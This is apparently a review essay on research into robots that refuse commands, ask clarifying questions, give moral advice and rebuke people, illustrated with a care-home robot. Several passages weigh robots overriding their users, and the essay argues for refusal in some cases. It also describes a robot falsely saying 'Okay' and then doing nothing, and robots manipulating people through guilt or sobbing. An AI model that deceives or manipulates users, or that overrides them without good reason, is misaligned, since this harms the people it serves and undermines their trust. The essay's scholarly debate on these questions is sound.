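|---|---|---|
| What the robot would believe is permissible | 331.1 | About 1.04 standard deviations |
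| What the participant believes is permissible | 309.6 | About 1.03 standard deviations |

A Bayes factor of 331.1 means the data were about 331 times as likely if the groups differed as if they did not. Relative to the other group, people who had seen the exchange about knocking over a computer became more tolerant of doing so and more inclined to think the robot would tolerate it too. Both differences are large by the usual standards of psychology.

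The experiment can't show that the robot's question was responsible, because the man's request also differed between the groups. Hearing someone calmly ask for a computer to be knocked over might be enough to make it seem acceptable. Jackson and Williams acknowledge this. They also consider what else participants might have inferred, for instance that the computers were not important after all, in which case participants would have changed their minds about the computers but not about vandalism. Both questions were also about what the robot may do, so the answers are little evidence of whether anyone would be readier to damage a computer themselves.

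### Checking each reading before asking

The solution is to do the moral reasoning earlier. *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests*, by Jackson and Williams, describes a program that lists the possible meanings of an ambiguous order and simulates each one in a copy of the robot's model of the world. The program records whether the robot could carry out each version without performing a forbidden action or causing a forbidden state, and if not, why not. The robot's response depends on how many versions pass this test.

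| Acceptable readings | What the robot does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Explains why it cannot do any of them | "Destroy the notebook": it says that it cannot destroy the green one or the red one, because destroying is forbidden |
| One | States its assumption and acts on it | "Get the vase": it says that it assumes the plastic vase, explains that fetching the fragile one is forbidden, and sets off |
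| Several | Asks, but only about those | "Get the notebook": it asks whether to get the green one or the red one |

In the middle row, the robot guesses, assuming that people usually want the permissible thing. Jackson and Williams argue that a wrong guess does little damage because the program has already checked the action. But the person might have meant a third vase that the robot couldn't see. Jackson and Williams suggest asking for confirmation first where a mistake would be serious. For example, if a carer says "give her the tablets" and only one of two packets passes the robot's checks, the robot should ask before handing them over.

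The method also becomes impractical when an order is very vague. "Take the thing to the place" could have thousands of interpretations in a cluttered building, too many to simulate and far too many to list aloud. A robot could then ask what "the thing" means without suggesting any candidates.

To test the repair, Jackson and Williams showed each of 80 people one of two videos. In both, a man alone in the office with a robot decides he deserves a bonus and asks it to steal the cash box. In one video, the robot asks whether he means the green box or the red box. In the other, it gives the new program's reply, that it can steal neither box because stealing is a forbidden action.

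People who saw the refusal thought the robot was less likely to regard the theft as permissible (Bayes factor 12,924.4). They also rated its reply as more appropriate (7,691.4) and the robot as more intelligent (797.6). They themselves considered it less permissible for the robot to steal the box, but the evidence for this difference, though strong, is much weaker (18.7).

This experiment removes the main doubt about the earlier one. Both groups heard the same request, so only the robot's reply can account for the difference. Viewers are also unlikely to have thought the act was harmless, since the man called it stealing. It is still unclear whether the question made theft seem more acceptable or the refusal made it seem less acceptable. Finding out would require a third group that heard the request without any reply.

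"Stealing is a forbidden action" gives a rule without a reason, and the man might take it for a technical restriction. Participants already knew why theft is wrong and could supply the norm themselves. "Entering that state is forbidden" would help them less if they didn't know that the vase was fragile.

Robots that run on language models can make the original mistake in a new way. The separate checker that Sermanet and colleagues proposed would stop the robot from touching the computer, but it screens only instructions to the robot's body, so it would not block the question "left or right?" To prevent the accidental signal, a designer has to check what the robot says as well as what it does.

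### Wrong, impossible or both

Sometimes an order fails several checks at once, and the robot has to choose which reason to give. For example, the carer might ask for a false entry in the medicine record on a night when the robot cannot connect to it. Mentioning only the lost connection implies that the robot would otherwise have obeyed, while mentioning only the nurse's reliance on the record may lead the carer to believe that the connection works. Giving both reasons takes longer and could make the moral one sound like an afterthought.

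Hanson, Briggs and colleagues, in *Stealing Is Wrong... and Too Hard to Pull Off Successfully* (2025), asked people which refusals they would prefer from a robot. In their videos, a small robot stands between two people, one of them asleep. The person who is awake tells it to push, drop or throw a cup onto the sleeper. The cup is empty, full of water or full of hot coffee, which gives nine orders that vary in how wrong they are and how badly the robot would perform them. Each of the 97 participants saw three orders, watched four possible refusals of each and picked the best, for a total of 291 choices.

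| Reason in the refusal | Times chosen | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|
| Moral reason alone | 132 | 45.4% |
| Moral reason and incapacity | 126 | 43.3% |
| No reason ("I cannot do that") | 20 | 6.9% |
| Incapacity alone | 13 | 4.5% |

The moral reason appeared in 89% of the responses people chose. Their preferences didn't change with the contents of the cup or the difficulty of the movement, even though they rated the order involving hot coffee as more wrong than the one involving an empty cup (6.5 against 4.7 on a seven-point scale). But people considered all the orders fairly wrong, so the experiment can't show what they would prefer when an order is only slightly improper but completely impossible to carry out.

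People who chose only the moral reason often said that nothing else was relevant. One wrote that the robot's throwing ability "should not be the decisive factor". Those who wanted both reasons tended to value a full account, or thought a person would stop asking after learning that the robot couldn't do it. The second view may be optimistic, because someone who hears that the robot would certainly miss if it threw the coffee might ask it to push the cup instead.

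Participants had also read beforehand that pushing was somewhat challenging for the robot, picking things up very difficult, and throwing nearly impossible. As Hanson and colleagues point out, they therefore learned nothing new when the robot said it was incapable. More people might want both reasons if they were meeting the robot for the first time, particularly if the limitation affected other things they needed. The carer has little use for hearing about the lost connection as an excuse for not falsifying the record, but she needs to know about it if she has real doses to enter later that night.

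A robot can give the moral reason for refusing only if its program has worked it out. A program that stops at the first failed check could often cite only incapacity, the least popular choice in the experiment. It should go on to test whether the order is permissible even when an earlier check has failed.

### Matching the words to the wrong

A robot that refuses a command on moral grounds frustrates what the person wanted to do and suggests that they should not have wanted to do it. Linguists who study politeness call this a threat to the person's "face", the public self-image that people try to protect. Jackson, Wen and Williams (2019), in *Tact in Noncompliance*, proposed that the threat should be proportional to the wrong, so that a robot refuses a small impropriety gently and a serious one firmly.

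Fifty-eight people watched videos of a robot teaching two students the board game Battleship. When one student leaves the room, the other asks the robot either to give a hint about how to win or to look in the absent student's wallet for money. The robot responds with a pointed question ("Are you sure that you should be asking me to look in her wallet?") or a rebuke ("You shouldn't ask me to look in her wallet. It's wrong!"). Every participant saw all four combinations of request and reply and rated the harshness of each reply from "not enough" to "too much".

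| Request | Pointed question | Rebuke |
|---|---|---|
| A hint about the game | About right (weak evidence) | Too harsh (Bayes factor 88,850) |
| A look in the wallet | Not harsh enough (weak evidence, 2.65) | About right (weak evidence) |

The pattern fits the proposal, but the evidence is strong for only one condition, which is also the only one where the robot became clearly less likeable. Jackson and colleagues conclude that a robot that isn't sure how serious an order is should choose the gentler reply. The choice of reply made no difference to whether people thought the robot should comply, and the researchers attribute this to both replies signalling that it would not. Unlike "left or right?", the pointed question challenges the request.

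Later experiments complicate the advice to be gentle, because some gentle replies do not sound like refusals. *What a Thing to Say!* (Mott, Fanganello and Williams, 2024) studied 31 people at an engineering university, who sat with a robot and played Riley, a character whose teammate has just left the room. Riley asks the robot to hand over the teammate's payment code, take minutes off the team's recorded time, agree that the teammate is unqualified, or join in a harmless prank. The robot answered each request in four styles, based on linguists' classification of how people soften criticism. *We Don't Ask Such Things* (Mott, Smith and colleagues) repeated the study with 200 people who watched videos online. The table gives average ratings out of 7, with the smaller study first.

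| Style | Sample of the robot's reply | Likely to be effective | Appropriate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | "No, that is absolutely wrong. Your request is unacceptable." | 5.32 / 5.17 | 5.11 / 5.76 |
| Formal | An apology, then "on this team, we don't ask such things" | 5.00 / 5.13 | 5.85 / 6.14 |
| Familiar | "Well, aren't you trying to get us written up today?" | 4.12 / 4.63 | 4.62 / 5.24 |
| Vague | "I'm surprised you asked that! What a thing to say." | 3.65 / 4.05 | 4.62 / 5.14 |

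In both studies, people thought the blunt and formal replies were more likely to work than the familiar and vague ones, and they found the formal reply the most appropriate of the four. Mott and her co-authors recommend "bounded proportionality", meaning that the robot should still adjust its firmness to how serious the wrong is, but only within direct, formal language. In the smaller study, the blunt reply did well against tampering with pay or times, while the formal one was better suited to insults and pranks.

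The larger study supports the preference for direct language more clearly than it supports proportion. It provides evidence that the most effective style does not depend on the request, but is inconclusive about whether the most appropriate style does. People judged the formal reply the most appropriate even though they rated it too polite for what Riley had asked (2.90, where 4 would be a perfect match). They seem to want a robot to be somewhat more courteous than the offence deserves. Mott and colleagues suggest that proportion might matter more across a wider range of wrongs, since all four in their study were verbal requests.

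Part of the result may simply reflect how clearly the robot refuses. The blunt and formal replies make clear that it disapproves and won't help, while the familiar and vague ones don't. One participant asked how a teammate was supposed to know whether the vague reply meant yes or no. To separate the effects of clarity and formality, researchers would need to test a friendly reply that clearly refuses, such as "Sorry, friend, I won't do that to Sam." On present evidence, the safest course for the care robot is to refuse explicitly and courteously.

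Approval ratings can also depend on gender, which makes them an uncomfortable guide to wording. Jackson, Williams and Smith (2020), in *Exploring the Role of Gender in Perceptions of Robotic Noncompliance*, repeated the Battleship experiment with 118 people and varied the gender of the robot's presentation and of the person giving the order. As Briggs and colleagues summarise the results, after a strong refusal men liked a male-presenting robot more and a female-presenting one less. Participants also considered the robot too polite when it refused a man. A company that tuned its robots' refusals to maximise approval could end up making only its female-voiced robots apologise for refusing to falsify records.

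### Reasons from rules and reasons from roles

A robot can justify a refusal by citing a rule or a role. The care robot could tell the carer, "Recording a dose that nobody has taken breaks the rules on medicine records." It could also say, "A good care assistant keeps a record that the nurse can trust." The robot refuses to make the same false entry in both cases, but the second reason connects accurate records to the assistant's job and to the nurse who depends on them. Researchers who favour this kind of reason often draw on Confucian role ethics, in which people become better by reflecting on roles such as parent, colleague or carer and practising what those roles require.

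In *Comparing Strategies for Robot Communication of Role-Grounded Moral Norms*, Wen, Kim and colleagues (2021) compared rule-based and role-based reminders in four online experiments with 316 people in total. Participants counted the words "a", "an" and "the" in passages from an 1847 book about trades. Between two passages, a robot on video either gave one of the reminders or continued with the instructions without one. In the rule-based reminder, the robot said that participants were obligated to provide high-quality data if they accepted payment. In the role-based one, it said that "a good paid research participant helps researchers by providing high quality data".

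Wen and colleagues expected the rule-based reminder to have the greater immediate effect. Most of their comparisons showed no effect of either reminder, and the two exceptions both favoured the role-based one. It improved accuracy in the experiment where people filled in an attitude questionnaire before the second passage (Bayes factor 15.1 for an effect). It also improved attitudes towards careful work in an experiment where people did the second passage before the questionnaire (Bayes factor 3.1, which is close to inconclusive).

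They think this suggests that role-based reasons need reflection or practice to take effect. The questionnaire may have made people think about what a good participant does, and the second passage gave them a chance to act that way. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results, and two positive findings among many null ones could easily be luck. The robot was also reminding people to do a dull job properly, which is very different from refusing to help them do something wrong. Hanson and colleagues mention later work by Wen, Han and Williams in which the kind of reason people preferred depended on the context.

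Explaining a refusal by the robot's role has one practical advantage over citing a rule. A carer who is told that a false entry breaks the rules can reply that rules have exceptions, but if the robot says that the nurse will use the record to decide the next dose, she has to deal with the nurse's problem. This advantage comes from naming the person who would suffer, which a rule-based refusal could also do. Somebody also has to define the role. If the company that sells the robot decides that a good care assistant never criticises the home, a refusal based on that role might protect only the company.

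### Whether a refusal overrides the user

Robots that refuse orders make people uneasy. IEEE Spectrum's *Researchers Teaching Robots How to Best Reject Orders from Humans* noted that the robot in the 2015 demonstrations ignores orders that would harm it, and asked whether this sets a dangerous precedent. It answered that nobody can realistically expect robots to obey every human they meet. That answer covers strangers, but someone who lives with the robot has a stronger claim to be obeyed, and may have good reasons for an order that the robot's designers never thought of. Briggs and colleagues accept that a refusal on moral grounds puts the standards of an organisation or society above the wishes of the person giving the order.

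The objection is more or less serious depending on what the robot does after giving its reason. It can refuse the order. It can object but comply, which leaves the decision with the person. Or it can refer the order to a human with the authority to decide, and wait.

Refusing to make the false record is easy to defend. The entry would harm the resident and mislead the nurse, neither of whom agreed to it. The carer can also still write the entry herself and answer for it, so the robot hasn't stopped her from acting. Refusal is harder to defend when a person can't act without the robot. If a resident needs the robot's arm to get out of bed, its refusal to lift her keeps her there.

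Objecting and then complying suits decisions that mainly affect the person making them. If the resident tells the robot to take her pill away because it makes her dizzy, the robot could say that a missed dose might harm her heart, then take the pill away and record that she declined it. Refusing to take it away would only pressure her. But a robot that complies whenever someone insists would be dangerous in the carer's case, because the carer would soon learn that she only had to ask again. In the tower experiment on robot protest, the robot gave in after repeated orders.

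The walking robot on the desk behaved better in this respect. It did not give in when the person repeated the order, but a promise to catch it removed its reason for objecting. Briggs and colleagues defend refusal mainly as a way to start this kind of conversation. They rewrite Isaac Asimov's story "Runaround", in which a robot gets stuck between an order to fetch selenium and the danger of damage to itself. In their version, the robot reports the danger, an engineer explains that people may die without the selenium, and the robot goes. This still leaves the robot vulnerable because it trusts what people tell it. When someone gives a reason that would make a dangerous order acceptable, the robot should check it if possible, for example by calling the nurse who supposedly said it was fine.

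Referral suits orders that the robot isn't competent to judge. If the resident asks for a second painkiller, neither her wishes nor a general safety rule settles the matter, but the nurse knows what else she has taken. Referral causes delay, though, and if the nurse is at another bedside at three in the morning, an unanswered referral amounts to a refusal. The home therefore needs to decide in advance how long the robot waits and whom it calls next.

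Referral also means telling someone else what the resident asked for. In the larger study by Mott and colleagues, about 20 of the 200 participants raised concerns about the data the robot collected, and some asked whether it would report inappropriate requests to a supervisor. Others asked whether it had authority over team members. A resident who discovers that her requests go to the manager may stop making them, including those that would have alerted the staff to her pain. The robot should therefore tell her whom it is about to contact and what it will say.

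A robot could avoid this friction by saying "Okay" and then doing nothing. Briggs and colleagues warn against this because it deceives people and leaves them with a false idea of what the robot does. The carer would go home mistaken about what was in the record, and the resident might lie awake waiting for a nurse the robot had never called.

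## Moral advice and rebukes from robots

When a robot refuses an order, the person can still do the task herself. Moral advice and rebukes are meant to influence her own conduct, so researchers have tested whether people act differently after hearing them. These tests have used small temptations, such as a chance to lie about a die roll to gain less than a dollar.

### One sentence against cheating

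Kim, Wen and colleagues recruited 240 people online for the first of these experiments, reported in *Robots as Moral Advisors*, and analysed the answers of 199. Each participant rolled a virtual die on an outside website and reported the first number. A one earned a $0.10 bonus, and the bonus rose by $0.20 for each higher number up to five, but a six earned nothing. The researchers couldn't see the rolls, so anyone could claim a five and collect $0.90.

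A small humanoid robot gave the instructions on video. For three of the four groups, it then added a sentence of advice drawn from duty-based ethics, virtue ethics (which is about character) or Confucian role ethics.

This design can't identify individual liars, but lying shows up in the totals. Suppose that a share c of a group would claim a five whatever they rolled, and that everyone else is honest. The share of the group that claims a five, s, is then c + (1 − c) ÷ 6, which gives

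c = (6s − 1) ÷ 5

The fourth column below applies this formula to the reported figures. The result is a rough estimate because some people may have told a smaller lie and claimed a four.

| Basis of the advice | What the robot added | Claimed a five | Estimated share of liars | Claimed a six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 18 of 51 (35%) | 22% | 5 |
| Duty | Cheating "is morally wrong behavior" | 20 of 53 (38%) | 25% | 3 |
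| Virtue | Cheating "will make you a cheater" | 23 of 48 (48%) | 38% | 2 |
| Confucian role | "A good MTurk community member would not cheat" at other workers' expense | 20 of 47 (43%) | 31% | 2 |

All four groups claimed significantly more fives than a fair die would produce. The three groups that heard advice each claimed slightly more fives than the group that heard none, but none of these differences was significant. Kim and colleagues see preliminary evidence for duty-based advice because it did better than the other two kinds. But it did no better than giving no advice, so at most it may have been the least harmful of the three.

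The group without advice had also heard a moral reason not to cheat. In the instructions, the robot told all participants that they shared a pool of $0.90 with the next participant, who would get less if they cheated. The experiment therefore tested whether one more sentence had any effect beyond that warning.

Kim and colleagues had expected the virtue sentence to work, because earlier research with human speakers found that "Don't be a cheater" prevented more dishonesty than "Don't cheat". They suggest that a robot calling someone a cheater may backfire. But the study had no human adviser for comparison, so the sentence or the setting, rather than the robot, could explain the result.

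The team followed this up with three studies involving 1,693 participants in total (Kim, Wen and colleagues, 2024, *Can robot advisers encourage honesty?*). Again, none of the three kinds of advice deterred cheating, even when the researchers introduced the robot as having moral capacities. With a sample that large, chance is an unlikely explanation for the result.

Kim and colleagues also found, without looking for it, that people who saw more moral capacity in the robot were more likely to cheat. The researchers attribute this to psychological reactance, the urge to push back when someone seems to be restricting one's freedom. The finding is only a correlation, and some other trait could explain both. Still, it gives some reason to doubt that people will heed a robot's advice once they see it as a moral agent.

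### Asking for generosity

Advice did seem to matter when the robot asked people to give something away. In *The impact of different ethical frameworks underlying a robot's advice*, Kim, Wen and colleagues report on 61 students at George Mason University. Each student spent about 15 minutes typing up handwritten invoices and earned nine tickets in a lottery for $50 gift cards. Pepper, a humanoid robot with a tablet on its chest, then told the student face to face about a charity event for fellow students in difficulty.

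The robot told every student that the choice was entirely up to them. It then gave one of two short speeches. In the duty-based speech, it said that "every human is obligated to act in accordance with principles of morality", and that the principle in this case was to help people in need. In the role-based speech, it reminded the student that they belonged to the university community, mentioned that a friend or a friend's friend might need help, and said what "a morally responsible friend" would do. Afterwards the robot lowered its head and shut down so the student could decide in private.

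Students who heard the role-based speech gave a median of seven tickets, compared with four among those who heard the duty-based speech. The difference was barely significant on a one-tailed test (p = .048), which counts only differences in the predicted direction. A two-tailed test would give a p-value of about .10.

Every student heard a speech, so the role-based speech may have raised donations or the duty-based speech may have lowered them. There is some reason to suspect that the duty-based speech lowered them. Among students who heard that speech, which appealed to universal principles, those who felt closer to other students gave fewer tickets (r = −0.61), the opposite of what Kim and colleagues had predicted. Closeness made no difference after the role-based speech. Perhaps people who already wanted to help their friends disliked hearing that an abstract principle required it.

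The speeches also differ in more than their ethics. One of them gives the listener particular people to think about, but a speech about duty could do that too.

Role-based reminders also did slightly better in Wen and colleagues' word-counting experiments, but they didn't reduce cheating. Perhaps they help when they bring to mind something the listener wasn't thinking about, such as a friend who might need the money. People who lie about a die roll already know that lying is wrong. If so, the care robot would do better to tell a carer "She asked this morning that nobody come in" than to say that promises matter, though nobody has tested this.

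### Blame for the adviser

People also form an opinion of whoever gives the advice. *I Need Your Advice... Human Perceptions of Robot Moral Advising Behaviors* (Starr, Malle and Williams, 2021) adapts the story of the runaway mine train. In this version, the repairman quickly asks a human or robot assistant for advice before deciding whether to switch the train.

The researchers wanted to know which standard a robot adviser should apply. Earlier experiments suggested that people expect robots to make the sacrifice more than they expect humans to. A robot could therefore recommend either what people would want a robot to do or what they would want the man it is advising to do.

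| Adviser and advice | Blame (0 to 10) | Trust in its ability (0 to 7) | Likability (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, switch | 3.30 | 4.66 | 3.48 |
| Human, don't switch | 3.39 | 4.19 | 3.20 |
| Robot, switch | 4.16 | 5.15 | 3.22 |
| Robot, don't switch | 5.26 | 3.86 | 2.96 |

Participants trusted and liked both advisers more when they recommended the switch, so the experiment does not suggest that a robot should recommend inaction just because its listener is human. Overall, they blamed the robot more than the human adviser, and the evidence for this was much stronger when the advice was to do nothing. They also had less moral trust, which covers being ethical and sincere, in the robot (3.66 against 4.55), whatever it recommended. A robot that recommended the switch got the highest score for ability, but participants still doubted its ethics.

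These blame ratings come only from people who were willing to treat a robot adviser as open to blame. Of the 370 people who read about a robot adviser, Starr and colleagues excluded the 38.9% who wrote that a robot isn't a meaningful target of blame. They also excluded people who thought that merely giving advice can't be blameworthy.

In *The Power of Advice*, Hanson, Starr and colleagues (2024) report two experiments, the first probably on the same 555 people and the second on 1,326 others. They conclude that people blame advisers much as they would if the advisers had made the decision themselves. The second experiment added a person or robot who received the advice and made the decision. Participants judged these deciders more harshly for ignoring moral advice, especially when a robot ignored a human.

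That penalty could change how carers in a care home respond to a robot's advice. Suppose the robot advises a carer to wake a resident for her medicine. The carer thinks the resident needs sleep, doesn't wake her, and turns out to be wrong. If colleagues judge the carer as the participants judged deciders, she will be in more trouble than if the robot had given no advice. She may start following its advice to protect herself, even when she knows the advice is wrong.

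### The Confucian case for rebukes

Unlike advice, a rebuke responds to a wrong that someone has already proposed. Zhu, Williams and colleagues (2020) argue in *Blame-Laden Moral Rebukes and the Morally Competent Robot* that a robot must be willing to rebuke people, even when that is impolite, to be morally competent.

Some researchers start from the claim that people take a robot's reply as a sign of which norms apply. Their main evidence is an experiment with two computers, although a later one with a cash box supports the claim better. If even an innocent question from a robot can make a wrongful act seem more acceptable, a robot has no neutral reply to a wrongful request.

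They then infer that a robot which recognises a wrongful request can use the same influence to strengthen the norm. They cite a study in which a robot responded to rudeness within a team with lines like "Whoa, man, that was inappropriate", and the team became more aware of the violation. But the fact that a careless reply weakens a norm doesn't show that a stern one will improve anyone's conduct. Kim and colleagues' participants heard an unambiguous moral message and cheated anyway. However, they heard it before they had proposed to cheat, and a robot that catches someone in the act might do better.

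The distinctively Confucian premise is that a friend's role includes speaking up when you are about to do wrong, and that a friend who only pleases you neglects your character. Zhu and colleagues argue that a robot that lives or works with someone for years plays a role of this kind, and so has a responsibility to care about what sort of person they are becoming.

They also claim that a rebuke can make a person blush and her heart race, and that these reactions belong to what the ancient Confucian philosopher Mencius called the heart of shame. He considered it one of four innate tendencies that can grow into virtues, and the virtue it can grow into is righteousness. With enough practice, the person would learn to question her own conduct and no longer need the robot to do it. Politeness also matters, but it gives way to more serious concerns, as when a bystander interrupts other people's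 quarrel.

Zhu and colleagues limit this conclusion in several ways. The rebuke should come before the act, since Confucius advised against censuring what is already past. The care robot should therefore object when the carer sends it into the bedroom, rather than afterwards at breakfast. It should rebuke her only if that is likely to make her reflect, and a hint may work better on someone who is already reflective. It owes less to strangers than to people it knows well. The approach works only if people see the robot as an agent.

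With these limits, "willing to rebuke" means "ready to rebuke when it would help", which is much easier to accept. But the argument then depends on evidence that rebukes help, and there is very little. Zhu and colleagues cite no study that followed anyone's character over time, and call for research on whether robots' rebukes produce shame and reflection at all. The condition about agency could also hurt as well as help, since the people who saw the most moral capacity in Kim and colleagues' robot cheated the most.

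### Shame and the robot that doesn't seem to judge

In *Robots, Rebukes, and Relationships*, the philosopher Alexis Elder (2023) takes up the claim about shame and points to evidence that robots help people learn because they don't make learners ashamed. Students who got comments on an essay draft from a program rewrote more of it than students who got comments from a teacher, whose criticism they tended to take as a personal attack. Language learners made more mistakes early on with a robot tutor, apparently because they were less afraid to try, but improved more in the long run. Older people may prefer a robot's help with bathing and using the toilet for similar reasons.

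Elder acknowledges that none of this is moral learning, but finds it ad hoc to claim, without further argument, that shame works differently in moral matters. One could also blame poor relationships between students and teachers, in which case more trust would let students accept a teacher's criticism.

Elder's solution is to treat a robot as a cartoon of a person. A smiley face has too little detail for anyone to read malice into it. Likewise, a robot can take on a basic role, such as tutor or colleague, without the history and suspected motives that make a human's criticism sting. This fits the Confucian ideal, in which mature shame is supposed to come from measuring oneself against an imagined exemplary person rather than from fear of other people's opinions. A robot with few personal features might be closer to that imagined observer than an irritable supervisor is.

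Although this idea is attractive, the evidence for it comes from essays and vocabulary. Elder also says that even vehement rebukes make a robot more likable when they suit the offence. The experiment with the game of Battleship supports a weaker claim, since its clearest result was that a harsh reply to a minor impropriety made the robot less likable.

Elder doesn't quite resolve a tension with Zhu and colleagues. If people accept a robot's correction because they don't feel judged, then the correction itself helps them, and it may be better to leave the blame out of a "blame-laden" rebuke. Elder also raises a doubt from within Confucianism, which asks people to use the names of social roles correctly and so might count calling a machine a friend as a mistake.

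The communication scholar David Gunkel is more comfortable with robots in social roles. In *Shifting Perspectives* (2020), he welcomes the move from asking what a robot is, for example whether it is conscious, to asking what it does to the people around it. A robot can have "rhetorical agency", the power to influence people by speaking, without being a person. Gunkel and the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh had already argued that moral status depends on relationships rather than inner properties. Critics replied that this view gives little guidance on how to behave, and Gunkel thinks the Confucian concern with people's moral development can supply some.

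Gunkel then offers a friendly rebuke to Zhu and colleagues, who had described a robot's long-term interaction with people as "deep learning" through which it might acquire transferable "moral knowledge". Deep learning refers to neural networks with many layers, and training such a network produces weighted connections that reproduce patterns in data. Gunkel doubts that anyone should call this knowledge. The idea of moral knowledge that transfers across situations also brings back the general principles that role ethics was meant to avoid.

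### Answering sexist abuse

Some of the best experimental evidence on robots that talk back concerns the people watching, though much of this debate is about people who are about to do wrong. In *Boosting Robot Credibility and Challenging Gender Norms in Responding to Abusive Behaviour*, Winkle, Melsión and colleagues (2021) showed 311 Swedish pupils aged 10 to 15 videos of Sara, a robot head with a female face and voice. Sara encourages two young people to study robotics and says it would especially like to work with girls, because "the future is too important to be left to men".

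The boy insults it. In the version for older pupils he also says that girls belong in the kitchen. The robot then gives one of three replies, shown here in the wording for that age group:

- "I won't respond to that."
- "That's not true, gender balanced teams make better robots."
- "No! You are an idiot. I wouldn't want to work with you anyway!"

The researchers took the first reply from Apple's assistant Siri, which answered insults that way in 2020. The other two replies both made the robot more credible to girls without changing how boys saw it, and the reasoned one may also have reduced boys' bias about girls and computing.

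Winkle, Jackson and colleagues repeated the experiment with 66 adults in the United States, 77 in Japan and 82 in Sweden (*Norm-Breaking Responses to Sexist Abuse*). A robot that answered back gained credibility in all three countries, whatever the viewer's gender or earlier biases. The researchers had reason to expect differences between countries, since norms about gender and politeness vary, and a Korean study had recommended that artificial agents answer abuse with empathy and an apology. With three replies and three countries, each group had only about 25 people, and the samples also differed in education and experience with robots.

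Credibility with an audience matters, particularly for a robot meant to interest girls in engineering. Winkle and colleagues ran the study because they worried that a robot with a woman's voice that puts up with insults might teach onlookers that women should too. But the boy was an actor, so the experiments can't show whether such a reply makes an abuser stop.

None of the replies is quite a moral rebuke by the definitions used here. The reasoned reply corrects a claim about who makes good robots but doesn't address the insult, while the aggressive one returns the insult without explaining why it was wrong. A natural next study would test a reply such as "That insults every girl in this room, and it isn't true", which combines a moral reason with the correction.

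### Whether a robot may blame anyone

Even when a rebuke is true, the speaker may lack *standing*, which is philosophers' term for the right to blame someone for a particular wrong. People commonly lose it through hypocrisy, through their own part in the wrong, or because the matter is none of their business. For example, a carer who is told off for falsifying a record can answer, "You're in no position to say that," if the colleague rebuking her falsifies records too.

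On the first night, the care robot rebuked the carer, saying, "You promised her privacy and then sent me in. That was wrong." The robot isn't a hypocrite if it normally keeps the rule about bedrooms. But it did take part in the wrong, and the carer could fairly point out that the robot opened the door.

She could also raise two objections that wouldn't apply to a human colleague. One is that she can't blame the robot back. People who hold others to a norm accept that others may hold them to it too. A colleague who rebukes her today may have to apologise to her next week, and will feel the blame. Nothing comparable happens to the robot, whatever it says. Many of Starr and colleagues' participants thought that blaming a robot made no sense. It would be natural for them to find blame *from* a robot just as odd, though the study didn't test this.

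The other objection is that the robot doesn't share the burden of the norm. Keeping a promise of privacy is harder for a carer at the end of a double shift, when she is behind with her round and her back hurts, than for a robot that only uses some battery while it waits in a corridor. Someone who has never been tired may be right about what she ought to have done and still misjudge how much blame she deserves.

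Neither objection is decisive alone. A retired nurse may still criticise how someone handles the night shift, even though she no longer bears its burdens. But she has borne them, and people can criticise her in return. The robot has never borne them and people cannot criticise it in return, which together give a good reason to deny that it can blame the carer on its own account.

Gunkel's approach suggests a different answer. If standing comes from relationships and the carer treats the robot as a colleague, the robot may have a colleague's standing. But a company designed the robot to seem like a colleague. If that were enough to give it standing, manufacturers could give their products the right to rebuke people by adding a warm voice and a name.

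A robot could instead speak for someone who does have standing to blame the carer. If the carer broke a promise, both the resident and the manager have that standing. When the resident asks the robot to pass on a complaint, she is the one blaming the carer, and the robot is delivering her message. This works only if the robot says whose complaint it is and the carer can reply to that person. The manager may be partly at fault himself, for instance because he put one carer in charge of thirty residents, and he shouldn't be able to avoid hearing about that by sending a robot.

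Most of what is useful in the rebuke doesn't depend on the robot's standing to blame. "You promised her this morning that nobody would come in" is true or false whoever says it, and the carer may have forgotten. She could equally be reminded by a child or a note on the door. The robot can add that following the order it has just received would break the promise, and ask whether to knock and wait instead. The carer then has the fact, the norm and an alternative, and can blame herself if she thinks she deserves it.

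Zhu and colleagues might object that a reminder without blame won't produce the shame that builds character. The loss is small on the evidence so far, since Elder's examples suggest that people often make better use of corrections when they don't feel judged. Deliberately arousing guilt or shame also raises problems, including the risk that the robot will manipulate the person instead of reasoning with her.

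A plain reminder may still be too weak in some cases. If a carer is about to hit a resident, the robot should say "Stop, that's wrong" as loudly as it can to prevent the blow and call for help, and nobody would question its standing to rebuke the carer.

### Taking a robot's word on right and wrong

A reminder leaves the carer to judge for herself, which she may sometimes not want to do. Suppose the resident's son asks what his mother said about him in confidence. Unsure whether to tell him, the carer asks the robot, which answers that it would be wrong. If she accepts this only because the robot said it, she is relying on moral testimony, which means taking a moral claim on someone else's word.

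People routinely rely on testimony for facts. The carer believes a drug is safe with milk because the pharmacist said so, and nobody thinks less of her for it. Relying on testimony in moral matters seems stranger, even when the adviser is a wise human. The carer might do the right thing without understanding why it is right. She then couldn't explain it to the son, and wouldn't know what to do if he asked about his mother's diagnosis instead.

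Moral advice from a robot calls for extra caution. A patient can check a pharmacist's record against how other patients fared, but there is no agreed list of correct moral answers for scoring a robot. The reason the robot gives may not be the one that produced its answer. And if the same model runs in a thousand homes, the same mistake will occur in all of them, whereas a thousand nurses would make different mistakes.

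Gunkel's doubt about "moral knowledge" would be a weak reason to ignore a robot's moral answers if they were reliably good. People rightly rely on a thermometer because it is accurate, even though it doesn't know anything. But it is very hard to establish that a robot's moral answers are reliable.

There is a case for sometimes deferring to the robot. People judge badly when they are exhausted, frightened or have something to gain, and the carer may know this about herself. A robot that has no stake in the son's gratitude could be a useful check on her. She could also make it a policy to stop and ask the nurse whenever the robot objects to something that can wait, because a short delay does little harm and a betrayed confidence can't be undone. She would then be treating the objection as a reason to reconsider, without yet accepting that it is right.

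The robot makes two factual claims and one moral one. The carer can check the first, "Your mother asked staff not to discuss this with family," in the notes. The second, "The home's policy forbids it," is about a rule that people made and can explain. The moral claim is that the request and the policy outweigh the son's wish to know, and the carer is well placed to judge that once she has the facts.

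The participants in Starr and colleagues' experiment seem to have judged advice in roughly this way. They trusted the robot more when it recommended saving the four miners, so they were judging the robot by its advice rather than simply deferring to it. But they were reading a story at leisure. A carer has much less freedom to disagree when a call bell is ringing and she expects to be blamed if she ignores the robot and turns out to be wrong. A care home that wants her to use her own judgment would have to promise not to use the robot's advice against her.

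## Protest, distress and guilt as appeals

Researchers have tested whether robots can change what people do by protesting, pleading, whimpering or making them feel guilty, and all of these have worked on some people. A carer who disagrees with a robot's advice has much less to argue with if the robot sobs than if it gives a reason. A sob also works for a trivial cause as well as a serious one, and it can work on people who don't believe the robot feels anything.

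### The robot and its red tower

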